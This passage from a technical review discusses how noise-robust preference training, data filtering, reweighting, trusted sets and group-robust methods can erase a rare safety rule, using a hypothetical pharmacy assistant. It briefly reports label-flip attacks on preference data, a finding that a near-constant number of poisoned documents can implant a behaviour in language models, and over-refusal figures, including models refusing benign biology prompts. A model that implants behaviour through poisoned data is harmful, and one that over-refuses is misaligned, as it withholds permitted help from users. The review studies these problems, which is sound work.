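The warm-up resembles the hot start in loss truncation, and the limit on the number of altered pairs would protect some of the refusals in a batch with many real errors. But mixing and capping both use the margin to decide which pairs to weaken. A refusal pair that the ordinary pairs have driven to *q* = 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 and conflicts with the emerging preference, so it could be subject to both. Mixing with a weight of 0.3 would lower the pair's pull from 0.9 to 0.6 before any capping. Neither affects a refusal pair whose margin stays positive.

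### Filtering

In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) present RAPPO, which removes what they call the hardest, most ambiguous samples. They argue that such pairs can dominate the gradient when the starting model is poorly aligned with human preferences. The pharmacy's starting model is poorly aligned in this sense because it habitually states doses, so the refusal pairs might well count as hard.

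RAPPO's results are good on average. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, was 34.8% above DPO's. The harmlessness score was 21.0% below DPO's, which is an improvement only if higher scores mean more harm. In another comparison, on the poster by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, toxicity fell from 6.30% with DPO to between 2.28% and 2.64% with three versions of RAPPO. A filter that removes hard pairs can evidently make a model safer overall, but an average toxicity rate can't show whether the filter removed the only pairs that teach a particular rule.

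*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents Trim-K, a defense against an attacker who flips up to *K* labels. Without using the labels or the losses, Trim-K removes the *K* pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most. In the simplified models that the paper's theory covers, these are the pairs whose two answers have the most different features. A refusal and a harmful answer differ more than two helpful answers with different wording, so the safety pairs in a mixed dataset could be among the first that Trim-K removes, even if every label were correct and the model had already learned the rule.

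Yang, Xu and Lai separate the error that the defence introduces from the damage that the attack still does. They bound the defence's error in the average gradient by 4βK/N, where *N* is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and *K* = 300, the bound is 0.12β. The 20 refusals together contribute at most 0.004β, so the defence could remove them completely without exceeding the bound.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) used a redescending loss, like the redescending estimator in the cold-store example, to find suspected errors among the preference pairs in HH-RLHF. Removing those pairs significantly improved alignment across several training methods. This is good evidence that most of the removed pairs harmed alignment, but not that all of them were errors.

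### Average safety and particular rules

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison on safety data in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They trained several models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K without adding any flips. Their method, ShaPO, is designed to keep the loss low even after small, damaging changes to the 1% of neurons most closely linked to safety. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge rated unsafe. The last column is for HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

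| Method | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 26.6 | 20.6 | 41.0 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 61.0 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 30.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ShaPO | 15.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

rDPO and Dr. DPO cut unsafe answers by three quarters or more on the two larger models, which is evidence against the idea that noise tolerance weakens safety training in general. Much of ShaPO's advantage seems to come from the Dr. DPO loss it builds on, because adding ShaPO's neuron-based step to plain DPO left the unsafe share on LLaMA-3-8B about the same, at 27.3% compared with 26.6%.

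The gains probably arose because safety is the majority preference in this dataset, so a method that strengthens the majority preference also strengthens safety. On the two larger models, the order of cDPO, DPO and rDPO also matches how strongly each pushes the model toward the labelled preference. rDPO may therefore have done better partly because it pushes harder, not because it corrects errors. Correction showed no clear benefit in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), which trained privately on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with exactly one safe answer. The ordinary log loss had a win rate of 61.5% and a debiased one 62.0%, each with a standard error or deviation of more than 2 points.

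Yang and Tao's team then flipped up to 40% of the training labels at random. DPO's win rate fell sharply, the robust baselines fell less, and ShaPO held up best. Several of the same researchers developed winsorized DPO and tested it in the same way, training four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels at random, and measuring safety on that dataset and others such as HarmBench. *CompassDPO* reports consistent improvements over DPO and related methods, especially with added flips.

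These tests all measure average safety across many types of harmful request, and their random flips are scattered errors of the kind the noise model describes. A model could violate a rule as rare as the pharmacy's every time, and the effect on the score would be too small to notice next to Dr. DPO's 22-point improvement on LLaMA-3-8B. No published study appears to measure whether a model obeys a known rare rule after robust preference training. This would not be hard to do. Researchers could add a small set of consistent pairs that teach one rule, train with each loss, and test on questions where the rule applies.

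Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *Cat-DPO* but do not test it. They observe that safety training usually combines all harms into one score, so a model can look safe on average but still be relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their method sets a separate safety margin for each harm category and adjusts it during training. A category is still much broader than a rule about children's doses, and Cat-DPO is not a noise-tolerant method.

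### Giving minority pairs more weight

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* (June 2026) does the reverse of filtering by keeping exactly the minority pairs that a general reward model gets wrong. A filter would probably discard these pairs as errors, but they contain the information the general model lacks, which a developer needs to make a model respect one community's preferences.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses "robust" in yet another sense, to describe a model that copes when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data, for example because the users live in another region. Unlike flip correction, which treats disagreement as a mistake, this approach treats it as a real difference between people.

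*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to PKU-SafeRLHF. One of its training methods concentrates on the worst outcomes, and another reweights groups of examples by how severe the harm is. Its experiments measure performance at separate severity levels, so they could reveal a failure that an overall average would hide, if the failure affects much of a level.

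Keeping the pairs that a general reward model gets wrong would also keep many of the pharmacy's errors, as would other ways of favouring surprising examples. This selection works only if the pharmacy knows where the pairs came from, for instance because the staff who wrote the rule also labelled them.

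## How safety datasets are built and cleaned

A few hundred examples have often been enough to change a language model's behaviour under ordinary training. This is the best evidence that a small set of constraint examples can still affect what a model learns. But those training runs gave every example its full weight, and the examples had already passed any earlier cleaning.

### How many examples are enough

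*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open language models, includes an early study of how safety changes with the amount of safety data. The developers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed, added between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, and scored the answers with reward models, which predict human ratings. As they added safety data, the average safety score rose substantially while the helpfulness score stayed level. The most unsafe answers disappeared only gradually, and the paper describes safety as a long-tail problem, where the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. The smallest addition, 1% of the safety data, was about 1,000 examples. This was 50 times as many examples as in the pharmacy's case, but a smaller share of the mixture (0.1% compared with 0.2%).

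In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and used the mix to fine-tune three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. Without these examples, one of the models gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop.

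In the most recent comparison, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on existing safety datasets, on random samples of 2,400 examples from each, and on LIS, their own set of 2,400. The table shows average results for a Llama 3.1 model, in percent. The two TRIDENT sets contain only harmful requests, while WildJailbreak and LIS also contain harmless ones that look harmful.

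| Training set | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, sample | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 |
| TRIDENT-Core, sample | 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 |
| WildJailbreak, sample | 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 |
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 |

For the TRIDENT sets, training on the first 2,400 examples made models nearly as safe as training on the full set. More data still helped in some cases. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the full TRIDENT-Edge set cut unsafe answers from 5.1% to 2.8%.

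*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example could restore the safety of models damaged by harmful fine-tuning. These models had been safe before, so the example probably revived a behaviour more than it taught one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour in a language model is nearly constant, whatever the model's size.

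These studies leave open what happens to a rare rule under noise-tolerant training. Their safety examples agreed with one another, and the general data presumably contained little that contradicted them. The models were also trained with ordinary losses, which give full weight to a refusal even when the model considers it improbable. With a robust loss, the same refusal can take more than a hundred times as long to learn, so a number of examples that is enough for an ordinary loss may be far too small for a robust one.

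The behaviour was also broad. Hundreds of refusals covering many kinds of harm can reinforce one another, and the tests used requests of the same general type. Bianchi's team did not label requests by category, so they could not tell whether their models remained more harmful in some categories than others. The form of the examples mattered too. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. The choice of examples can matter as much as their number, and *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing randomly chosen safety examples into task-specific training gave inconsistent results.

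### Refusals that spread too far

A model can also generalize a small set of refusals too widely. Bianchi's team tested their models on 50 harmless requests from an early version of *XSTest* (2023), a test suite with questions such as how to kill weeds. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of these requests. *XSTest* attributes this behaviour to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to words that often appear in unsafe requests rather than to what the person is asking.

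The Llama 2 developers saw false refusals increase as they added safety data. With all the data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. An average over ordinary requests can therefore hide a rule that a model applies too widely, as well as one it never learned.

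Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data had too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Developers now often include such examples. The safety data in *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) contain 2,538 unsafe requests and as many harmless requests on sensitive topics. For LIS, Li's team used Gemini 3.0 Flash to rewrite harmless requests until a safety classifier flagged them, and also used Gemini to check that they were still harmless.

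How much contrasting examples help depends on the test. After training on the TRIDENT sets or samples from them, the Llama model refused 56% to 64% of the harmless requests in *XSTest*. It refused 35% after training on LIS and only 6% after training on all of WildJailbreak. On the FalseReject test, the WildJailbreak model refused 49% and the LIS model 11%. FalseReject inspired how Li's team wrote their harmless requests, which may partly explain the LIS model's advantage on that test.

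Another approach changes the refusals themselves. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested training data in which the refusal statement was moved or removed, including some answers that kept only the explanation. These changes are meant to reduce false refusals and had a negligible effect on six general benchmarks.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models on public test suites and found that they rarely failed the classic over-refusal tests, which check whether models refuse harmless requests. Results can still be very different in specialized subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts in 92% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. They also don't show why the models refused, and the cause could be a deliberate policy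 of caution about biology.

The pharmacy's assistant could make the same mistake by refusing to tell a parent how to store a child's medicine. The company could prevent this by adding conversations about children in which the assistant answers normally. But those conversations would closely resemble the ones in which it refuses, and some cleaning methods treat different responses to similar conversations as a sign of error.

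### Finding wrong labels by comparing neighbours

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues searched for wrong labels in 11 datasets used to train harmless language models. Seven came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with separate labels for toxicity, threats, insults and so on. The other four contained conversations with AI assistants.

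Their method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the texts with the most similar lists. It assumes that close neighbours have the same true label, so any disagreement between them must come from errors. In a simplified version, each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two neighbours then have different labels with probability

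2e(1 − e)

If 10% of neighbouring pairs disagree, the label error rate *e* is about 5.3%. The full method also uses groups of three neighbours to estimate separate error rates for harmful and harmless labels. It then ranks the examples with each label by how well their neighbours support that label, and changes the worst-supported labels. The estimated error rate determines how many it changes.

Valid differences between neighbours also raise the estimated error rate. If the pharmacy had 20 refusals and 20 ordinary answers about children, and the method could not tell the two kinds of question apart, about half of the neighbouring pairs would disagree. The formula would then put the error rate near 50%, even if every conversation were correct.

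Zhu and colleagues flagged 6.16% of the labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless dataset. Annotators probably caused only some of the errors in Harmless. The dataset originally recorded which of two conversations was less harmful, but Zhu's team split each pair and labelled that one harmless, even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4% of them.

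Zhu's team asked in-house annotators to recheck 2,000 toxicity labels, 1,000 that the method had flagged as wrong and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators agreed with 415 of the proposed corrections and disagreed with 189 of the unflagged labels. A flagged label was therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the method does find errors. But by the annotators' judgement, accepting every proposed correction would have fixed 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong. In 561 of those 585 cases, the method had proposed changing the label from non-toxic to toxic.

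A second check gave much more favourable results. For each of three datasets, one person judged about 200 examples with the help of explanations from ChatGPT. By this person's labels, cleaning raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.3% for toxicity, from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% for SafeRLHF. The toxicity result is hard to reconcile with the first check. The method changed only 4.8% of the toxicity labels, so almost all of the changes would have to be right to produce a gain of 4.3 points. The first check deserves more weight because its flagged labels alone outnumbered the second check's toxicity examples five to one, and its annotators did not work from a chatbot's explanations.

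Models trained on the corrected labels generally did better. On the 2,000 rechecked comments, the F1 score of BERT, a small language model, rose from 47.3 to 53.9. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a model finds with the share of its toxic verdicts that are right. It does not count harmless comments correctly accepted, so a model that calls more comments toxic can score higher despite extra false alarms. Gains were smaller on test examples where the original and corrected labels agreed. On such examples from BeaverTails, BERT's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.1%. That test leaves out every example whose label the method changed, so it cannot show whether the changes removed valid exceptions.

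Using the method to choose what people should review avoids most of this problem. Zhu's team estimated that if 3% of the comments were toxic but labelled non-toxic, reviewing only the comments the method flagged would find just over half of these errors with about a tenth of the work of random checking.

### Errors and minority judgements

Zhu and colleagues did not count how many of the flagged labels were defensible. For toxicity, the in-house check gives a rough minimum of 585 in 1,000, the cases where a second group of annotators sided with the original label. Some of the other 415 may also have been defensible.

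Labels also depend on the threshold chosen. Zhu's team counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters called it toxic. For threats and insults the threshold was 10%, so a comment could count as an insult even if nine out of ten raters disagreed. Some corrections also look wrong. In one SafeRLHF conversation, the user asked how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant described supposed mechanisms before admitting that there was no proof. The method changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

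Human raters often disagree about safety. DICES is a dataset of 350 conversations with an AI model, and 123 people rated each one. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for these ratings, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models used as raters also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

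Dataset builders usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, criticizes this practice for treating disagreement as noise and silencing minority views. Adding raters makes a minority view even less likely to win. If 30% of possible raters consider an answer unsafe, their view wins 22% of the time in a vote among three randomly chosen raters, but almost never among 123.

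Oesterling's team distinguishes three reasons raters may disagree: they misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. To tell these apart, the team fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels, using features such as whether a text mentions a weapon. In a test, they instructed one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

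This approach groups labels by rater, as the earlier calculation grouped the pharmacy's conversations by subject. A judgement that looks like a random error in one conversation may follow a rule the rater applies throughout. In DICES, some raters consistently objected when the AI model changed the subject instead of refusing. College-educated raters as a group objected to a reply recommending tea for a cough, which could count as medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less accepted it.

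Consistent judgements can still be wrong, however. Some DICES raters consistently marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had written, although the instructions asked them to judge only the AI model's reply. Oesterling and colleagues could identify this as an error because they knew the instructions, which the labels alone do not contain.

They also suggest keeping minority judgements by adding each group's distinctive rules to those fitted to the majority vote. Because their rules can only mark a text as unsafe, never as safe, this would preserve a minority's objections but not its view that something is acceptable. A model trained on the resulting labels might refuse more harmless requests.

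### Filters that keep the clearest cases

Some developers avoid disputed examples by training only on clear ones. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, fix safety problems in a released model by adding a short trained prefix to its input. They train the prefix partly on preference pairs in which the preferred answer comes from a safer model and the rejected one from the model they want to fix. If S is a risk score, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, a pair stays in the data only if

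|S(y⁻) − S(y⁺)| > τ₁ and S(y⁺) < τ₂

The first condition requires a wide gap in risk between the two answers, and the second requires the preferred answer to be acceptably safe. Arif's team argues that pairs with a small gap give a weak or misleading signal, and that a model should not learn to prefer one harmful answer just because another is worse.

Whether this filter keeps a pair depends on what the risk score measures, not on how rare, outvoted or surprising the example is. If the pharmacy used a score for toxic language, a polite refusal might get a risk of 0.01 and a polite answer with a child's dose 0.03. With a minimum gap of 0.3, the filter would discard all 20 refusal pairs, and adding thousands more would not help. If the score were based on the pharmacy's own policy, it could rate the dose as very risky, and the filter could keep every pair. The filter can also keep mislabelled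 pairs, because the first condition ignores the sign of the difference. A pair whose preferred answer is the riskier one can pass if that answer's risk is below τ₂.

Methods that remove repetition could also remove most of the examples that teach a rule. Li's team chose the harmful requests for LIS by looking at features in a language model's internal activity, such as one associated with biological weapons. They kept the features that were more common in safety data than in general data, then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word. This favours requests on unusual topics, which add features the set doesn't yet have. But once the set includes one of the pharmacy's refusals, the other 19 may add almost nothing new, and the method could leave them out. Deduplication, which removes near-identical texts, could do the same if the refusals all used the same wording.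 The rule would then depend on a single example, which a noise-tolerant learner would have even more trouble distinguishing from an error.

Developers' accounts show that filtering can affect safety training, although the two clearest cases involve deliberate choices. Writer kept refusals out of the fine-tuning data for Palmyra x6. The Llama 2 developers chose not to filter their pretraining data aggressively, partly to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. They also observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, so removing unsafe text from pretraining data may mean that developers need more safety examples later.

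## Weights, trusted sets and constraints

A developer who knows which examples teach a rule can exempt them from data-cleaning software and treat them differently in training. The simplest way is to make them count more. The developer can also use a few checked examples to judge the rest of the data, or reject any model that does not fit the marked examples.

### Repetition and weights

The robust losses scale an example's pull by p^a, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's answer, so multiplying the example's loss by 1/p^a restores the full pull. The table gives this weight for a pharmacy refusal at two probabilities. The last column gives the constant weight at which the probability of a refusal in the single-logit model rises from 0.001 to 0.5 as quickly as it does under the NLL.

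| Loss | Weight at 0.02 | Weight at 0.001 | Constant weight for equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 7.1 | 32 | 8.1 |
| *a* = 0.7 | 15 | 126 | 23 |
| *a* = 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 128 |

No constant weight makes the robust loss match the NLL at every probability. At *a* = 1, a weight of 1,000 gives the right pull at a probability of 0.001, but at 0.5 the pull is 500 times too strong. If the developer has already marked the refusals, it is easier to train on them with the plain NLL and use the robust loss for everything else.

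The weight may also have to overcome contrary examples. When 60 conversations about children include a dose and 20 contain refusals, a weight of 3 on the refusals brings the probability of refusal to 0.5 under the NLL, and a weight of 27 brings it to 0.9. At *a* = 1, any weight above 3 eventually drives the probability to 1, and any weight below 3 drives it to 0.

Weighting an example has no effect if a filter removes it, but repeating the example can get some copies past the filter. If the pharmacy includes each refusal 20 times, the data contain 400 copies. A filter that drops the 3% of conversations with the highest losses then removes 311, so at least 89 copies remain even if all 311 are refusals. Repetition does not work against deduplication or against Levine and Feizi's partition voting, which hashes identical copies to the same voter.

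Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that repetition and weighting, which researchers often treat as interchangeable, are equivalent if every training step uses all the data, but not if it uses a small batch. With batches of 100, only about 18% of the pharmacy's batches would contain a refusal, and a weight of 100 would make the updates from those batches very large. Gradient clipping might then cancel much of the weight's effect. With 100 copies of each refusal, a typical batch would contain about 17 refusals, and the updates would be steadier.

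Li's team saw this difference when they trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's length was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with repetition. With repetition, the model learned Romanian faster but was also more likely to overfit. To address this, they repeated the rare languages heavily at first and later returned to natural proportions. Compared with using natural proportions throughout, this raised scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.1 points for the smallest languages and lowered them by 0.2 points for the largest.

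Both techniques require the developer to know which examples to favour, and both magnify any mistakes in those examples. If the favoured examples accidentally include a refusal of an adult's ordinary question, a weight of 100 makes that refusal count as much as 100 correct answers to adults.

### Why weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can lose all effect. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the networks leaned towards the favoured class. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test photograph, slightly more than the 78% for networks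 that were weighted identically but had different random starting values.

The explanation lies in how the NLL behaves once a network has fitted an example. Let *m* be the margin, the logit of the recorded answer minus that of its rival. When *m* is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight *w* changes it to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect on the loss as lowering the margin by ln 256, or 5.5. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its margins, and 5.5 is negligible next to very large margins. For linear classifiers, the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and neither weighting examples nor adding exact copies of them changes this boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for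 deep learning*, worked out the theory and extended it to weights that the training process adjusts.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that the effect of weights fades because of the loss, not the size of the network. If the loss on a well-fitted example instead shrinks like 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin, a weight of 256 acts like dividing the margin by 256, and this effect does not weaken as the margins scale up. Unlike the noise-tolerant losses, this change affects examples the model already fits well. On cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one, and on a sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 photographs, this loss with weights beat the weighted NLL by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Their theory for linear classifiers calls for large weights, close to the cube of the imbalance, or about 1,000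 for a ratio of ten to one.

Fading is less of a worry in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but in Byrd and Lipton's test on pairs of sentences, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Stopping early preserves some of a weight's influence. Penalizing large parameter values does too, because it keeps the margins from growing without limit.

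Byrd and Lipton's networks fitted their training photographs whatever weights the photographs were given, but the weights did not change the networks' decisions about new photographs. Removing training photographs of one class did change those decisions, and weighting did not correct the resulting imbalance. For the pharmacy, adding 20 refusals with different wording and medicines may therefore do more than doubling the weight of the existing 20.

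### Trusted sets and loss correction

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used one to work out how the remaining labels had gone wrong. Their gold loss correction has three steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, errors included.
2. Apply it to the trusted examples whose true answer is *i*, and average the probability it gives to each answer *j*. This estimates C_ij, the chance that the untrusted data record *j* when the truth is *i*.
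3. Train a new network. On untrusted examples, convert its predictions into predictions of the recorded answer using C before computing the loss. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

The gold correction greatly reduced test error when the label errors were artificial. Hendrycks's team changed CIFAR-10 labels from one class to another, with 5% of the data trusted, and averaged the results over mislabeling rates from zero to 100%. The average test error was 53.3% without correction, 39.6% with training on the trusted examples alone, and 6.6% with the correction.

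It can even recover a rule that most of the relevant examples contradict. Suppose refusals occur only in conversations about children, where 60 old conversations state a dose and 20 refuse, and the trusted set has ten such conversations, all refusals. The first network gives a refusal a probability of 0.25, so the estimated chance that a true refusal appears in the data as a dose is 0.75. If the new network gives refusal a probability *s*, its predicted share of recorded refusals is 0.25*s*, ignoring the scattered errors. That matches the observed 25% only if *s* is 1. Liu's version of loss correction, which assumed the same error rate for both answers, strengthened the majority answer in this case.

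The correction depends on errors being spread evenly within a class. If the data also contained 500 correct refusals of other requests, and the trusted set reflected that mixture, the estimated error rate for refusals would be only about 10%. The equation would become 0.9*s* = 0.25, and *s* would be 0.28. If the trusted set had no refusals, the method could not estimate the refusal row of C. The new network trains directly on any wrong label in the trusted set, and the label also distorts the estimate, since with ten trusted refusals each one supplies a tenth of it.

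### Weights learned from trusted examples

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, started from a contradiction. Methods for noisy labels favour low-loss examples, while methods for rare classes favour high-loss ones. A dataset can have both problems, and Ren's team argues that without an unbiased reference set the task of correcting it has no clear definition. Their method gives each example *i* in a batch a weight proportional to

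max(0, gᵢ · ḡ)

where gᵢ is the example's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient over the trusted examples. The product is positive if training on the example would also lower the loss on the trusted set. An example that would raise that loss gets a weight of zero. All this takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

If the pharmacy picked 100 trusted conversations at random, there would be an 82% chance that none concerned a child. The trusted set would then pull the parameters that affect all conversations only towards stating a dose, and the training set's refusals would get no weight. One refusal in the trusted set may be enough to change this, but perhaps not immediately. If the model gives that refusal a probability of 0.001, its pull is about 1, while 99 ordinary answers at 0.9 each have a combined pull of 9.9 in the opposite direction. Once the ordinary answers pass 0.99,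 the refusal's pull is larger, and the training set's refusals gain weight. This would happen sooner on parameters specific to children.

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this kind of method for very wide networks. Early in training, examples that agree with the trusted set rise to full weight, and those that conflict with it fall to zero. These example weights then stay the same while the network learns the trusted examples. Once the network's loss on the trusted examples is close to zero, it provides little signal for adjusting the weights, and wrong labels can regain influence.

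Zero weights may explain why a trusted set can succeed where fixed weights lose their effect. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that many weighting schemes do no better than ordinary training in such networks, as long as every weight stays above zero. Giving an example zero weight removes it from training, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples does change a network's decisions. But the theory assumes that inputs with the same answer resemble one another and inputs with different answers do not. The pharmacy's data probably violate that assumption, because a parent's question about a dose looks much like an adult's.

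### RHO-LOSS

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to speed up training by skipping examples that are useless or already learned. They first train a small model on held-out data. At each step of the main training, they draw a large batch, keep the tenth of it with the highest scores, and train on that. The score, called RHO-LOSS, is

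(loss under the current model) − (loss under the held-out model)

An example the current model has learned scores low because its first term is small. A wrong label also scores low, because neither model predicts it. The table applies the formula to the pharmacy, with plausible values for the held-out model.

| Conversation | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
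| Labelling error | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Refusal, rule absent from held-out data | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Refusal, rule present in held-out data | 3.9 | 0.11 | 3.8 |

The priority of the 20 refusal conversations depends on whether the held-out data taught the held-out model the rule. If that model has not learned the rule, a refusal scores the same as an error, and lower than an ordinary conversation. If it has, the refusals get top priority until the main model has learned them too.

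On Clothing1M, RHO-LOSS needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that ordinary training reached in 50. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels wrong, it reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 28% for a method that always chose the examples with the highest losses. But when 20 of CIFAR-100's classes supplied 80% of the data, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer photographs from the 80 rarer classes than random choice would have.

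For Clothing1M, Mindermann's team trained the small model on 10% of the training data. A random tenth of the pharmacy's data would contain two refusals on average, which is unlikely to be enough, and none at all 12% of the time. The company would do better to deliberately put half the refusals in the small model's training data. In their ethics statement, Mindermann and colleagues make the related suggestion of using an unbiased held-out set to specify that all groups matter equally.

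The held-out data therefore serves as a kind of specification, and RHO-LOSS gives errors in it the same priority as rules. If a faulty script had put refusals of adults' questions about one medicine in both the training and held-out sets, RHO-LOSS would prioritize those refusals. Prioritizing examples of a rule also doesn't guarantee that the final model follows it, because the method only selects which conversations to train on and never checks the final model's behavior.

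### Raising the weight of the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains for the least favourable of several possible mixtures of data. In the version for groups that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2019, training minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Each group *g* has a weight q_g, which the algorithm multiplies at every step by

e^(ηL_g)

where L_g is the group's average loss and η a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Wei's fairness regularizer also needs groups, but it penalizes differences between them instead of following the worst one.

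Suppose the pharmacy has two groups, children and everyone else, with equal starting weights. Each of the 20 refusals then counts 499 times as much as any other conversation. If the average loss stays at 3.9 for children and 0.2 for everyone else, and η = 0.1, the children's weight grows by another factor of 40 relative to the other group's in ten steps. As the model learns to refuse, the loss on the children's group falls and the weight moves back.

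This requires a group label on every training example, and the group has to match the rule. It also does little for outvoted examples. If the group includes the 60 old conversations that state a dose, raising its weight strengthens them as much as the refusals, and the refusal's probability still settles at 0.25. The group's loss cannot fall below 0.56, so the method can keep raising the group's weight without any benefit.

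Good results on the training examples from each group do not guarantee good results on new examples from those groups. According to Wang and colleagues, Sagawa's team found that large networks trained with the NLL also needed regularization for group DRO to work, for much the same reason that weights lose their effect. When Wang's team combined group DRO with their own loss on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 8% better than with a competing loss designed for imbalanced data.

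Without group labels, DRO can concentrate on the worst-fitting individual examples, which are the ones outlier removal discards. DRO would train only on the 300 worst-fitting conversations, which the pharmacy's filter discarded, and two thirds of them are errors.

DORO, which Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to do both. It drops a small share of the highest losses as presumed outliers, then trains on the worst of what remains. Zhai's team reported better and more stable results than with DRO alone. If the pharmacy drops the worst 2% and trains on the worst 1% of the rest, the first cut removes the 200 errors, and the refusals make up a fifth of the 98 conversations used for training, a hundred times their natural share. This works only if the refusals have a slightly lower loss than the errors. Otherwise the first cut removes all 20 refusals, and DORO gives the extra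 weight to the 20 errors left behind.

### Limits on single examples

Handa and Rinard's Forced Accuracy option required a program to fit the marked examples. The equivalent for a neural network is to minimize the average loss while keeping the loss on each marked example *j* at or below a limit *b*. The usual approach combines the two in a Lagrangian:

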